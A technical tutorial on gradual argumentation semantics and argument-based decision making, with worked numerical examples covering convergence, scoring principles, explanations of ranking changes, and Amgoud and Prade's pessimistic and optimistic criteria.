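3. For the target, π is now 0.28 − 0.45 = −0.17, so its final strength is 0.5 × 0.83 = 0.415.

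If x also supported the target directly, the target's strength still couldn't be calculated before step 2. Amgoud and Ben-Naim therefore order arguments by the longest chain that leads to each one. A single pass in this order is enough, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

In a cycle, no argument can go first. The usual solution is to begin with the initial strengths, recalculate every argument from the values of the previous round, and repeat until the numbers barely change. If the two arguments in the Nixon diamond, which attack each other, both have initial strength 1, the h-categorizer gives each of them the values

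1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.6, 0.625, 0.615, …

which approach 0.618. This number solves the equation s = 1/(1 + s), so another round would not change it. If the evidence from Nixon's party has an initial strength of only 0.5, the argument for pacifism ends at 0.78 and the one against it at 0.28.

Three witnesses who discredit each other in a circle also get 0.618 each, because each has one attacker of the same strength. The h-categorizer thus avoids the unequal treatment of odd and even cycles that Pollock objected to in Dung's semantics.

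For the three attack-only semantics, Amgoud and colleagues prove that repeating the calculation always makes the strengths converge to the only set of values that satisfies the formulas. Other semantics lack this guarantee. For example, under DF-QuAD, the strengths of two arguments that attack each other, both with initial strength 1, alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

### Scores for assumption-based argumentation

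In assumption-based argumentation, an attack may need several assumptions at once. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gives each assumption an initial strength and adds a step before the usual two. This step combines the strengths of the assumptions in an attacking or supporting set into a single number.

In their example, "have a picnic" is an assumption with initial strength 1, and its contrary is "a picnic is a bad idea". A rule derives this contrary from two other assumptions, that the forecast is bad and that no friends are around. These have initial strengths 0.1 and 0.2, and nothing attacks them. With DF-QuAD for the remaining steps, there are two ways to score the picnic:

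- Multiplying the two strengths gives an attack of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the picnic ends at 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.
- Taking the smaller one gives an attack of 0.1, so the picnic ends at 0.90.

If both assumptions had strength 1, either method would give an attack of strength 1, and the picnic's strength would fall to 0. Extensions cannot express this difference. They exclude the picnic in both cases, because no argument attacks the two assumptions against it.

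Rapberger and colleagues choose multiplication and the minimum because an attack should not become stronger when it needs more assumptions, or be stronger than its weakest assumption. Adding the strengths would give 0.3, which breaks both conditions. The choice between multiplying and taking the minimum matters most for long derivations. An attack that needs ten assumptions of strength 0.9 has strength 0.35 with the product and 0.9 with the minimum. The product is appropriate if each assumption could fail independently, but it makes the attack too weak if they all depend on the same source.

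If an assumption has several attacking sets, each set gets its own number, and the aggregation step combines these numbers as if they came from separate attackers. If the rules derive an assumption from a set of other assumptions, that set supports it. In a cyclic graph, the program repeats all three steps until the strengths settle.

Rapberger and colleagues compare this with a more familiar method that builds complete arguments first. It gives each argument an initial strength based on its assumptions, again by product or minimum, then scores the graph with an ordinary gradual semantics. The two methods agree on the picnic example, but they differ if a new assumption of strength 0.5 attacks "no friends are around". Using the minimum, scoring the assumptions lowers "no friends are around" from 0.2 to 0.1. The weakest assumption in the attack on the picnic is still at 0.1, so the picnic stays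 at 0.90. Scoring whole arguments instead halves the strength of the argument against the picnic from 0.1 to 0.05, and the picnic rises to 0.95. The first result fits the idea of a weakest link better, because the doubted assumption was not the weakest.

### Scores for attacks on attacks

People sometimes accept two arguments but deny that one counts against the other. Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex therefore give attacks initial strengths too, and let arguments attack them. In their example, two people discuss a washing machine:

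- c (0.5): the machine no longer works, so we need a new one.
- d (0.3): environmental policy forbids new appliances and requires repairs.
- a (0.5): a do-it-yourself website offers cheap and easy repairs.
- b (0.8): the machine works after following the website's instructions, but repairing a breakdown would be costly and complex.
- g (0.8): the website is unreliable.

Arguments c and d attack each other, each with strength 0.7. Argument b attacks a with strength 0.2, and its attack on c, which we call p, has strength 0.7. Since b relies on the website, g attacks p with strength 0.5, and we call this attack q. Arguments a and d attack q with strengths 0.4 and 0.8, respectively, because even an unreliable website can be useful.

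One formula now covers arguments and attacks alike. If x is either of these, then

s(x) = w(x) / (1 + the sum of h(s(r), s(source of r)) over all attacks r on x).

The function h combines the strength of an attack with that of the argument behind it. If h is the minimum, the website argument a falls to 0.5/(1 + 0.2) = 0.42, because b's attack on it has strength 0.2 and b has 0.8. The values of c, d, p and q depend on each other, so the calculation has to repeat:

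| Round | c | d | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Limit | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The case for a new machine ends up slightly stronger than the case for repair. The doubt about the website weakens b's attack from 0.70 to 0.54, but this strengthens c very little. Without g, c's final strength would be 0.26.

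As in graphs without attacks on attacks, the maximum can replace the sum, so that only the most serious attack counts. The final strength of c is then 0.33. Another variant multiplies w(x) by e^(−m), where m is that maximum, and gives c a strength of 0.30.

The choice of h can have a larger effect. Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex also allow the average of the two strengths, set to 0 if either is 0. With the average, b's attack on the website argument counts for (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5 instead of 0.2, and a falls to 0.33. This seems hard to justify if the strength of an attack represents its relevance, because a barely relevant objection from a reliable speaker can then greatly weaken an argument. Multiplying the two strengths would be a natural alternative, and it works when nothing attacks the attacks. But when arguments can attack attacks, the paper's proof that the formulas have exactly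 one solution doesn't cover the product.

Some objections should affect arguments and attacks differently. In another of the paper's examples, someone predicts that a novel will be boring because its plot resembles that of a boring novel. A friend objects that the covers are very different, and the reply is that covers have nothing to do with content. The objection about the covers would at most weaken the comparison between the novels, but the reply completely defeats the objection.

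For such cases the paper defines *hybrid* semantics, which use one formula for arguments and another for attacks. One version uses the minimum for h to score arguments and the average to score attacks. Suppose an argument and an attack both have initial strength 1, and each faces two attacks of strength 0.2 from sources of strength 1. The argument's final strength is 1/(1 + 0.4) = 0.71, and the attack's is 1/(1 + 1.2) = 0.45.

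Even this version does not fully capture the example of the novel. If all the initial strengths are 1, the reply about the covers only halves the objection's strength, so the prediction that the novel will be boring ends at 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 instead of returning to 1. For a decisive reply to cancel the objection's attack, the formula for attacks would have to reduce the objection's strength to 0, which division by a finite number cannot do.

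## Choosing a scoring method and testing its scores

The formulas in the previous section can rank the same arguments differently. Oren and Yun (2022), in *Inferring Attack Relations for Gradual Semantics*, give an example about some tomatoes:

- a (0.9): the tomatoes are a week and a half old, so they may be rotten.
- b (0.7): tomatoes keep for longer in the fridge, and these were in the fridge.
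- c (0.7): a friend ate one this morning and it tasted fine.
- d (0.6): the friend is bad at tasting whether food is rotten.

Arguments b and c attack a, and d attacks c. Under the h-categorizer, c gets a final score of 0.44 and a gets 0.42, so the friend's evidence (c) ranks above the argument from age (a). Under the max-based semantics, c also gets 0.44, but a gets 0.53 and ranks above it. Before relying on such a ranking, a user needs to know how the methods differ and how easily the result would change.

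### Principles for comparing methods

Researchers compare gradual semantics by checking them against general principles. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) separates principles that any well-behaved method should meet from optional ones, which reflect a choice about how arguments ought to combine. The table lists the main principles of the first kind and some that define the type of method under study.

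| Principle | Requirement | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Only the graph and the initial strengths count | Renaming an argument changes no score |
| Independence | Unconnected arguments make no difference | A debate about tax does not affect one about penicillin |
| Directionality | Influence follows the arrows | If a attacks b and no chain leads back from b, a new attacker of b does not affect a |
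| Equivalence | Equal starts and equally strong attackers and supporters give equal scores | Two arguments at 0.6, each with one attacker of 0.3, end level |
| Stability | An argument without attackers or supporters keeps its initial strength | 0.7 stays 0.7 |
| Neutrality | Arguments of strength 0 have no effect | QuAD fails, because a supporter of strength 0 can raise its score |
| Monotonicity | Losing an attacker or gaining a supporter never lowers a score | Withdrawing an objection does no harm |
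| Reinforcement | A weaker attacker or a stronger supporter never lowers a score | An attacker falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and its target does not fall |
| Weakening | If the attackers outweigh the supporters, the score falls | Two attackers and one supporter, all of strength 0.8, lower the score |

*Strengthening* is the reverse of weakening. The remaining principles divide the popular methods:

- *Franklin*, named after Benjamin Franklin: an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out. Methods that add up strengths satisfy this, but DF-QuAD does not. With attackers of 0.5 and 0.4 and a supporter of 0.4, its combined value π is −0.3. If we remove the equal pair, π becomes −0.5.
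- *Counting*: every further attacker lowers the score. The max-based semantics fails, since only the strongest attacker matters.
- *Duality*: attacks and supports have mirror-image effects. Under the Euler-based semantics, an attacker of strength 0.8 lowers an argument from 0.5 to 0.39, but a supporter of the same strength raises it to 0.65 instead of 0.61.
- *Open-mindedness*: enough opposition or support can bring a score as close to 0 or 1 as one likes. The Euler-based semantics fails because a score never falls below the square of the initial strength.

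Whether a scoring method satisfies a principle can depend on how one reads the principle. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, counts DF-QuAD as open-minded, while Alfano and colleagues do not. If an argument has attackers but no supporters, the attackers can bring its DF-QuAD score arbitrarily close to 0. But if it has a supporter of strength 1, π cannot be negative, so no number of attackers can lower the score below its starting point.

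### One strong attacker or several weak ones

Suppose that argument a has one attacker, which nothing attacks, and argument b has three attackers, each of which has an unattacked attacker. *Ranking Arguments With Compensation-Based Semantics* (Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues, 2016) describes three ways to rank a and b. If the quality of attackers takes priority, b ranks higher because its attackers are weak. If the number of attackers takes priority, a ranks higher because it has fewer. If several weak attacks can compensate for a strong one, a and b may rank equally.

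No method can produce all three answers. The max-based semantics ranks b above a, and the cardinality-based semantics does the reverse. The h-categorizer allows compensation, but at a fixed rate. With initial strengths of 1, two such weakened attackers equal one strong one, as in the previous section, so three of them lower b's score to 0.40, below a's 0.50.

Amgoud and colleagues make the rate adjustable. Their method gives each argument a *burden*, with lower burdens better:

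burden(x) = 1 + (sum over attackers y of 1/burden(y)^α)^(1/α)

Here α is a positive number that the user chooses. An argument without attackers has burden 1, so a has burden 2. Each attacker of b also has burden 2, so b has burden 1 + 3^(1/α)/2. This is 2.5 when α = 1, which makes a better off, and about 1.56 when α = 10, which makes b better off. The two burdens are equal when 3^(1/α) = 2, which gives α ≈ 1.585.

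A user can therefore choose α by judging how many objections, each with one unanswered reply, should together count as much as one objection with no reply. If that number is n, α should be log₂ n. For four objections, α is 2.

Amgoud and colleagues think the choice among the three answers depends on the application. For example, compensation is appropriate when three minor criteria in a decision together matter as much as one major criterion.

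### Known faults

Meeting the principles does not guarantee sensible scores. Alfano and colleagues find that quadratic energy satisfies all twelve principles they check, but they still object to some of its results. They test the methods on very small graphs, starting with an argument of initial strength 1 and a single attacker of strength 1. Quadratic energy lowers the argument's score to 0.5, and DF-QuAD lowers it to 0. Under the MLP-based and Euler-based semantics, the score stays at 1 however many attackers the argument has and however strong they are.

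An argument that starts at 1 stays there under both semantics. The MLP-based semantics converts the initial strength w into odds, which are infinite when w = 1. The Euler-based formula subtracts a multiple of 1 − w² from 1, and that multiple is 0 when w = 1. Arguments that start at 0 also stay there. This does not violate weakening as Mossakowski and Neuhaus define it, because their definition exempts arguments at either end of the scale. A fixed strength may even be useful for a fact that no objection should lower.

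For the MLP-based semantics, avoiding initial strengths of exactly 0 and 1 is enough. An argument that starts at 0.99 falls to 0.40 if its attackers exceed its supporters by 5. Under the Euler-based semantics, the same argument cannot fall below 0.98.

DF-QuAD has a different problem. A single attacker of strength 1 reduces an argument to 0, whatever its initial strength. Adding one supporter of strength 1 returns the argument to its initial strength, even if it has a hundred attackers of strength 1, because each side then has a combined strength of 1 and π is 0. This violates weakening. Strengths close to 1 cause nearly the same problem. With ten attackers and one supporter, all of strength 0.99, π is only about −0.01.

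The methods that add up strengths respond to the difference between total attack and total support, not their ratio. Two attackers of strength 1 with no supporters give α = −2, and so do 102 attackers and 100 supporters of the same strength. If the target starts at 1, quadratic energy gives it a final strength of 0.2 in both cases. Alfano and colleagues consider this wrong because the second debate is almost evenly balanced.

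Whether the difference between the number of arguments for and against is the right measure depends on what the arguments represent. If each argument represents a gain or loss of the same size, the difference is the right measure, because 100 gains and 102 losses leave someone as badly off as two losses. If the arguments are witness reports, 102 reports against 100 are much weaker evidence than two against none.

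### Testing the 2026 modification

Alfano and colleagues address this by replacing α with δ from the previous section, where δ = α × |α| / T and T is the total strength of either both sides or the stronger side. Suppose a target that starts at 1 has seven attackers and five supporters, all of strength 1. If T covers both sides, δ = −2 × 2/12 = −1/3, and the target's modified quadratic energy score is 0.90 instead of 0.2. If T covers only the stronger side, the score is 0.75.

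They also generated 600 graphs in which α stayed close to −2 while the number of supporters rose from 1 to 1,000. The scores from the three older sum-based methods stayed about the same distance from the initial strengths, but the new scores moved closer to them as the two sides became more balanced. The experiment confirms that the formula works as intended, but it does not test whether people would judge the debates the same way.

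One of the paper's formal claims is false. It states that if one argument has at least as high an α as another, it also has at least as high a δ. An argument with total support 0 and total attack 2 has an α of −2, which is higher than the −2.1 of an argument with support 10 and attack 12.1. But the first argument's δ is −2, which is lower than the second's −2.1 × 2.1/22.1 ≈ −0.20. These δ values take T as the sum of support and attack. If T is the stronger side instead, they are −2 and −0.36, so the claim fails for both choices of T. The paper's example also refutes the claim, since two attackers alone and seven attackers against five supporters have the same α, which would require the same δ, but their δ values differ. No method that takes proportion into account could preserve the order given by α.

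Differentiating δ does establish a weaker property, that extra support never lowers δ and extra attack never raises it. The error therefore does not undermine the claim that the new methods satisfy monotonicity.

The modification can also nearly erase the stronger side's advantage when the two sides are fairly close. Suppose an argument at 0.5 has an attacker of strength 1 and a supporter of strength 0.8. Ordinary quadratic energy lowers it to 0.48. The modified version, with T as the total of both sides, lowers it only to 0.4998 because it squares a number that is already very small. The paper's other proposal, drl with γ = 1, gives 0.49, which keeps more of the attacker's advantage.

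### Whether the scores settle

Every well-behaved method that works in the two steps of aggregation and influence settles on acyclic graphs, as Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove. For graphs with cycles, the guarantees depend on how many attackers and supporters each argument has:

| Method | Guaranteed to settle with at most | Known to fail for some graphs with |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD, initial strengths strictly between 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
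| Quadratic energy | 1 | 2 |
| Euler-based | 4 | 6 |
| Euler-based, using only the strongest attacker and supporter | any number | none |

The limit of four comes from the slope of the Euler-based formula, since a change in α changes the score by at most a quarter as much. If no input changes by more than 0.1, four inputs can change α by at most 0.4 and the score by at most 0.1. The slope is slightly less than a quarter when the initial strength is above 0, so the changes shrink from round to round. With enough inputs, they can grow. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that no well-behaved method that sums attacks and supports settles on every graph. The earlier guarantee still holds for attack-only methods, such as the h-categorizer.

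Potyka gives a small example in which the strengths fail to settle. Arguments a and b start at 0.9 and 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other. In the first round of DF-QuAD, a has an attacker of strength 0.9 and a supporter of strength 0.1, so π = −0.8 and a falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while b rises to 0.82. In the next round, a has the stronger supporter and rises again. The swings grow until a alternates between values close to 0 and 1, as the second column of the table shows. The strength of b is always 1 minus that of a.

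| Round | a, full steps | a, half steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

The third column shows a remedy, which is to move each score only part of the way towards its newly calculated value. With half steps, a approaches 0.643, which satisfies the DF-QuAD formula. Steps of 0.8 are still too large. As the steps shrink towards zero, the process becomes continuous, and each score changes at a rate equal to the value the formula gives minus the present score. Potyka proves that if this process settles, the result satisfies the original formulas, and that on acyclic graphs it gives the same scores as before. In 2018 he knew of no graph on which it failed, but had no general guarantee for cyclic ones.

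Another remedy is to divide the combined value by a constant before it affects the score. Dividing π by 1.9 makes the example settle, but at 0.705, so this changes the final score as well as how the method reaches it. It also limits how far the scores can move. If we divide π by 2, no argument can lose more than half its initial strength. The last method in the table above always settles, but it has the same drawback, since no score can move by more than 0.25. Smaller steps avoid this trade-off between settling and letting scores move freely.

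Alfano and colleagues report that the scores from their new methods settled for at least 95% of 3,000 test graphs, each with 100 to 3,000 arguments. They also state that a smoothed version of drl settles for every γ if each argument lies on at most one cycle. This cannot be right, because if two arguments of initial strength 1 attack each other and γ = 3, both strengths fall to almost 0 in the first round, return to almost 1 in the second, and keep alternating. Alfano and colleagues' separate guarantee for small values of γ does not cover this case.

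### What a score means

Final strengths are not generally probabilities of acceptance, but under DF-QuAD the two sometimes agree. Suppose b attacks a, and a and b are independently present with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. Argument a is accepted only if it is present and b is not, which has probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. DF-QuAD gives a the same final strength if we use these probabilities as initial strengths.

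The probabilities and the DF-QuAD scores no longer agree if a also attacks b. When both arguments are present, the grounded extension is empty, so each is accepted only when the other is absent. The probability of acceptance is still 0.4 for a, and is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for b. The DF-QuAD scores must satisfy a = 0.8(1 − b) and b = 0.5(1 − a), which gives 0.67 for a and 0.17 for b. The 0.67 reflects a balance between a and an attacker that a has itself weakened, not the share of cases in which a is acceptable. A score is therefore most useful for comparing arguments under the same method, and a threshold chosen for one method may be wrong for another.

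Besides votes and trust in a source, initial strengths may represent the likelihood of an argument's premises, as Oren and Yun note, or a source's success rate or a number of likes or retweets, as Potyka suggests. These measure different things, so scores are hard to interpret when a graph uses probabilities for some arguments and popularity for others. An initial strength should also describe an argument before anyone considers its attackers and supporters. If it comes from voters who had already read the objections, the calculation counts those objections twice.

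Mossakowski and Neuhaus suggest scoring votes on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for an even split. This raises the question of what should happen when an argument with a negative score attacks another. In their example, someone supports a higher minimum wage because it would help poor people, and an opponent replies that poverty is God's punishment for sinners. If most people reject the reply, some formulas count its attack as support for the original argument. Others give the attack no weight, which seems safer, since a bad objection is not evidence for the claim it attacks.

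### Finding what would reverse a result

When new information reverses a ranking, users may want to know which change was responsible. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, use a method that adds the strengths of an argument's supporters to its starting strength, subtracts those of its attackers, and does not confine the result to the range 0 to 1. In their example, argument b, for buying a commodity, starts at 1, and argument c, for selling it, starts at 5. A market condition a, with strength 1, supports b and attacks c. The final strengths are 2 for buying and 4 for selling.

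Three things then change. The initial strength of a rises to 2, a new argument e of strength 3 attacks c, and a new argument d of strength 1 attacks a and supports e. Buying now has 2 and selling has 0. The paper distinguishes three kinds of explanation:

- A *sufficient* explanation is a set of changes that would have upset the old order without the others. Adding e alone gives 2 against 1, so it is sufficient. Raising a alone gives a tie at 3, which also counts.
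- A *counterfactual* explanation is a sufficient set whose removal restores the old order while the other changes remain. Removing e gives 2 for buying and 4 for selling, so e qualifies. Undoing the change to a only produces a tie at 1.
- A *necessary* explanation is a set of which at least one member had to change. In this case it contains a and e.

In a long debate, a score may also cross a decision threshold several times. *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik, 2026) calls an argument *safe* if its score is at or above the threshold at every stage, and *live* if its score is at or above the threshold at the end. An argument that is live but not safe deserves more caution, because its acceptance depends on when the debate stopped.

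A user can also test a result before anything changes. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, look for the smallest total change to the initial strengths that would produce a different ranking. In the tomato example, under the h-categorizer, changing one initial strength at a time puts a above c in each of these cases:

| Argument | Present initial strength | Strength needed | Change |
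|---|---|---|---|
| a, age of the tomatoes | 0.90 | above 0.935 | 0.035 |
| b, the fridge | 0.70 | below 0.620 | 0.080 |
| c, the friend's tasting | 0.70 | below 0.678 | 0.022 |
| d, the friend's poor taste | 0.60 | above 0.652 | 0.052 |

The ranking of a and c is not reliable, because hardly anyone could justify choosing 0.70 over 0.67 for the friend's evidence. By contrast, if nothing else changed, b would have to fall from 0.70 to below 0.44 before c could overtake it.

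Sometimes no permitted change works. If the user may change only arguments from which no chain leads to either of the two being compared, the scores of those two stay the same. Under DF-QuAD, the Euler-based semantics and quadratic energy, if two options have exactly the same attackers and supporters, the one with the lower initial strength cannot overtake the other unless the user changes the initial strength of one of them.

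For larger graphs, Kampik and colleagues use a search that repeatedly adjusts the initial strengths in the direction that most reduces errors in the ranking. They tested it with DF-QuAD on 100 random layered graphs for each of four layouts. When the search could adjust every argument's initial strength, it found a solution in 99% to 100% of graphs. When it could adjust only the middle layers, it succeeded in 83% to 87% of graphs with three final arguments to rank, but only 24% to 33% of those with eight. When it could adjust only the first layer, it almost always failed. A failed search does not prove that a result is robust, because the search may have missed a solution.

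### Reaching any wanted ranking

With some scoring methods, a user who can change every initial strength can produce any ranking. Libman, Oren and Yun (2024) prove this in *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* for a family of attack-only methods that includes the h-categorizer, max-based and cardinality-based semantics. They study the *inverse problem* of finding the initial strengths that produce the wanted scores on a given graph.

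The h-categorizer shows why. Its formula divides the initial strength by 1 plus the sum of the attackers' scores, so multiplying a wanted score by that number gives the initial strength it needs. To reverse the original ranking of the tomato arguments completely, we can choose scores of 0.4 for a, 0.3 for c, 0.2 for d and 0.1 for b. The initial strengths must then be:

- a: 0.4 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.56
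- c: 0.3 × (1 + 0.2) = 0.36
- d: 0.2
- b: 0.1

If a calculated initial strength is above 1, we can shrink all the target scores in the same proportion until that strength is at most 1, without changing their order. But not every set of scores is possible. For example, an argument cannot end at 1 if it has an attacker that ends at 0.5, because it would have to start at 1.5.

The reverse calculation can legitimately be used to check someone's judgements after a debate. Given how strong each argument now seems to them, it finds the initial strengths that would justify those judgements, and the person can then say whether those initial strengths are plausible. Recovering the attacks from known initial and final strengths is harder. Oren and Yun prove that deciding whether a suitable set of attacks exists is NP-complete for the h-categorizer and cardinality-based semantics, but easy for the max-based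 semantics.

The result also means that a ranking from one of these methods is no more objective than its initial strengths. Anyone who can adjust these strengths after seeing the scores can get the ranking they want without changing any attacks. An organisation that uses such scores should therefore settle the initial strengths, and the reasons for them, before running the calculation.

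## Deriving the pros and cons of each option

Facts about penicillin alone don't imply that a doctor should prescribe it. The doctor must also have a goal, such as curing the patient. An argument for or against an option therefore combines beliefs with goals. Amgoud requires that goals never justify beliefs, so a patient's wish to be free of allergies is not an argument that he is free of them.

In what follows, we assume that the beliefs are consistent and so are the goals. If the beliefs conflict, some option arguments depend on disputed premises, and the user has to settle those disputes first.

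### Building the arguments

Amgoud and Prade start from a knowledge base in which each statement has a degree of certainty, a set of goals in which each goal has a degree of priority, and a list of options. Both degrees run from 0 to 1. A *pro* for an option d consists of a set of premises S and a set of goals C such that:

- S is consistent with d.
- S and d together entail every goal in C.
- S contains no unnecessary premise, and C leaves out no goal that S and d entail.

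A *con* has the same form, except that S and d entail that every goal in C fails.

The strength of a pro is the smaller of two numbers. One is the certainty of its least certain premise, as in the weakest-link rule. The other is 1 minus the priority of the most important goal that the pro leaves unmet. Either number is 1 if there is no such premise or goal. A pro is therefore strong if its premises are certain and it leaves no important goal unmet.

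Suppose a drug is certain to clear an infection, a goal with priority 1, and has certainty 0.6 of relieving pain, a goal with priority 0.5. The pro that includes only the first goal has certainty 1 but leaves out pain relief, so its strength is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The pro that includes both goals leaves none out, but its weakest premise has certainty 0.6, so its strength is 0.6. The second pro is stronger, although it relies on a doubtful premise.

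Amgoud and Prade measure the *weakness* of a con as the larger of 1 minus the certainty of its least certain premise and 1 minus the priority of the most important goal that fails. A con is therefore weak if any of its premises is doubtful or if it concerns only a minor goal. Sometimes a con needs no premises. In a variant by Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, in *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks*, one goal is not to take an umbrella, so the option of taking one defeats that goal by itself.

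### The umbrella example

Amgoud and Prade apply these definitions to an example by Craig Boutilier. Someone sees a cloudy sky and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The goals are to stay dry, with priority 1, and not to be overloaded, with priority 0.3. The person is certain that:

- the sky is cloudy
- an umbrella keeps its owner dry but overloads him
- anyone without an umbrella is not overloaded, but gets wet if it rains
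- nobody gets wet if it doesn't rain.

The only uncertain statement is that a cloudy sky means rain, which has certainty 0.8. There are two pros and two cons:

| Argument | Least certain premise | Goal that determines the second number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro taking it: it keeps one dry | 1 | misses "not overloaded" (0.3) | strength min(1, 0.7) = 0.7 |
| Pro leaving it: nothing to carry | 1 | misses "dry" (1) | strength min(1, 0) = 0 |
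| Con taking it: it overloads one | 1 | defeats "not overloaded" (0.3) | weakness max(0, 0.7) = 0.7 |
| Con leaving it: clouds mean rain, and rain means getting wet | 0.8 | defeats "dry" (1) | weakness max(0.2, 0) = 0.2 |

Taking the umbrella has the stronger pro and the weaker con, so it is the better option whether one compares pros or cons. If the certainty that clouds mean rain falls to 0.2, the con against leaving it at home has a weakness of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the con against taking it. Someone who compares cons then leaves the umbrella at home. Comparing pros still favors taking it, because neither pro relies on clouds meaning rain.

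### The pessimistic and optimistic criteria

Pros and cons lead to different choices here because they correspond to two attitudes to risk. These attitudes come from *possibility theory*, which ranks situations by how plausible they are without assigning probabilities. The plausibility π of a situation is 1 minus the certainty of the most certain statement that it violates, and its desirability μ is 1 minus the priority of the most important goal that it violates. If it violates nothing, the value is 1. Two criteria then evaluate an option:

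- The *pessimistic value* is the minimum of max(μ, 1 − π) over all situations. It is low if some plausible situation is bad.
- The *optimistic value* is the maximum of min(μ, π) over all situations. It is high if some plausible situation is good.

With certainty 0.8 for "clouds mean rain", the umbrella example has four situations that do not violate a certain statement:

| Situation | π | μ | max(μ, 1 − π) | min(μ, π) |
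|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rain | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Umbrella, no rain | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| No umbrella, rain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No umbrella, no rain | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The pessimistic value is 0.7 with the umbrella and 0 without it, and the optimistic value is 0.7 with it and 0.2 without it. The pros and cons gave the same numbers. By Amgoud and Prade's two theorems, the strongest pro gives the pessimistic value in general, and the cons give the optimistic one.

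The pessimist looks at pros because he gives an option credit only for goals that it provably achieves. The optimist looks at cons because he assumes that an option will meet a goal unless there is a proof that it won't.

A pro of strength α guarantees a pessimistic value of at least α because max(μ, 1 − π) is at least α in every situation in which the person chooses the option. If the situation violates a premise of the pro, that premise has certainty at least α, so 1 − π is at least α. If it violates none of the premises, it meets every goal in the pro. The goals not in the pro have priority at most 1 − α, so μ is at least α.

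Conversely, suppose the pessimistic value is α. Then every situation that satisfies all the statements whose certainty is at least α also satisfies all the goals whose priority is above 1 − α. The option and those statements therefore entail those goals, which gives a pro with strength at least α.

The table also shows why the pessimist's choice does not depend on how certain rain is. Rain without an umbrella has plausibility 1 whether the certainty of rain is 0.8 or 0.2, because low certainty of rain does not imply certainty that it will stay dry. Only evidence of dry weather can change the pessimist's choice. If we replace the uncertain statement with "these clouds do not bring rain", with certainty 0.9, there is a new pro for leaving the umbrella that achieves both goals and has strength 0.9, so even the pessimist leaves the umbrella at home.

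The pessimistic criterion is a milder form of *maximin*, an older rule that ranks options by their worst possible consequence, however unlikely. A pessimist in Amgoud and Prade's sense ignores extremely unusual consequences. The optimistic criterion similarly generalises *maximax*, which ranks options only by their best possible consequence. Amgoud and Prade suggest using it to break ties between options that are equal under the pessimistic criterion.

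### Options with several cons

Each option in the umbrella example has a single con. If an option has several, the optimist should judge it by the strongest, the one with the lowest weakness. Let c be the certainty of a con's least certain premise and p the priority of its most important goal. Every situation either violates a premise, so π is at most 1 − c, or defeats the goal, so μ is at most 1 − p. The optimistic value therefore cannot exceed the weakness of any con.

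Amgoud and Prade's definition reverses this comparison, so that an option is preferred if at least one con against it is at least as weak as every con against the other option. Suppose that the certainty of rain is again 0.8, and that leaving the umbrella has a further con because it makes one look careless, which defeats a goal of priority 0.1. This con has weakness 0.9, more than the 0.7 of the only con against taking the umbrella. Under the published wording, adding this con makes leaving the umbrella the better option, but under the formula for the optimistic value, the value of leaving it stays at 0.2.

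The wording is probably a slip, because just before the definition, Amgoud and Prade explain that they are looking for options against which all the arguments are weak, and that the "least weak" ones therefore matter. Amgoud and Prade (2006) returned to both criteria in *Explaining Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty by Argumentation* because a formula alone does not show users why one option is better than another. An explanation that cites the weakest con would mislead them. The definition should also assign the value 1 to an option without cons.

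Even with the comparison corrected, the cons don't account for goals that can each be met but not all together. Suppose an evening train leaves a traveller time to see a friend or visit a museum, but not both, and these goals have priorities 1 and 0.6. Neither goal is bound to fail, so the train has no con and would get the value 1. But in the best situation the traveller sees the friend and misses the museum, so the optimistic value is only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For the cons to match the criterion, the impossibility of meeting several goals together must also count as a con. Its weakness should then depend on the least important of those goals, since a sensible person would give that one up.

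### Building arguments from a scheme

Amgoud and Prade's method needs a complete list of beliefs, goals and degrees before it can produce an argument. Ouerdane, Maudet and Tsoukias's *Argumentation Theory and Decision Aiding* cites Gordon and Walton's objection that such lists are rare in practice, because people usually collect the information while deciding. An *argument scheme*, a pattern that people fill in case by case, does not need such a list.

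Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon developed a scheme for practical reasoning. Its arguments have the form "in these circumstances, we should perform this action, which will achieve this goal, which promotes this value". For instance, the sky is cloudy, so we should take an umbrella, which will keep us dry, which is good for our health. Such arguments give only defeasible support. Each of the scheme's *critical questions* concerns a way an argument can fail, and the argument fails if a question has no adequate answer.

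Most of these questions have a counterpart in Amgoud and Prade's model:

| Critical question | In the example | Counterpart in Amgoud and Prade's model |
|---|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as described? | Is the sky really cloudy? | lower certainty for a fact |
| Will the action achieve the goal? | Does an umbrella help in a strong wind? | lower certainty for a rule |
| Is there another way to achieve it? | Would a raincoat do? | a further option |
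| Does the action have bad side effects? | Is the umbrella a burden? | a con |
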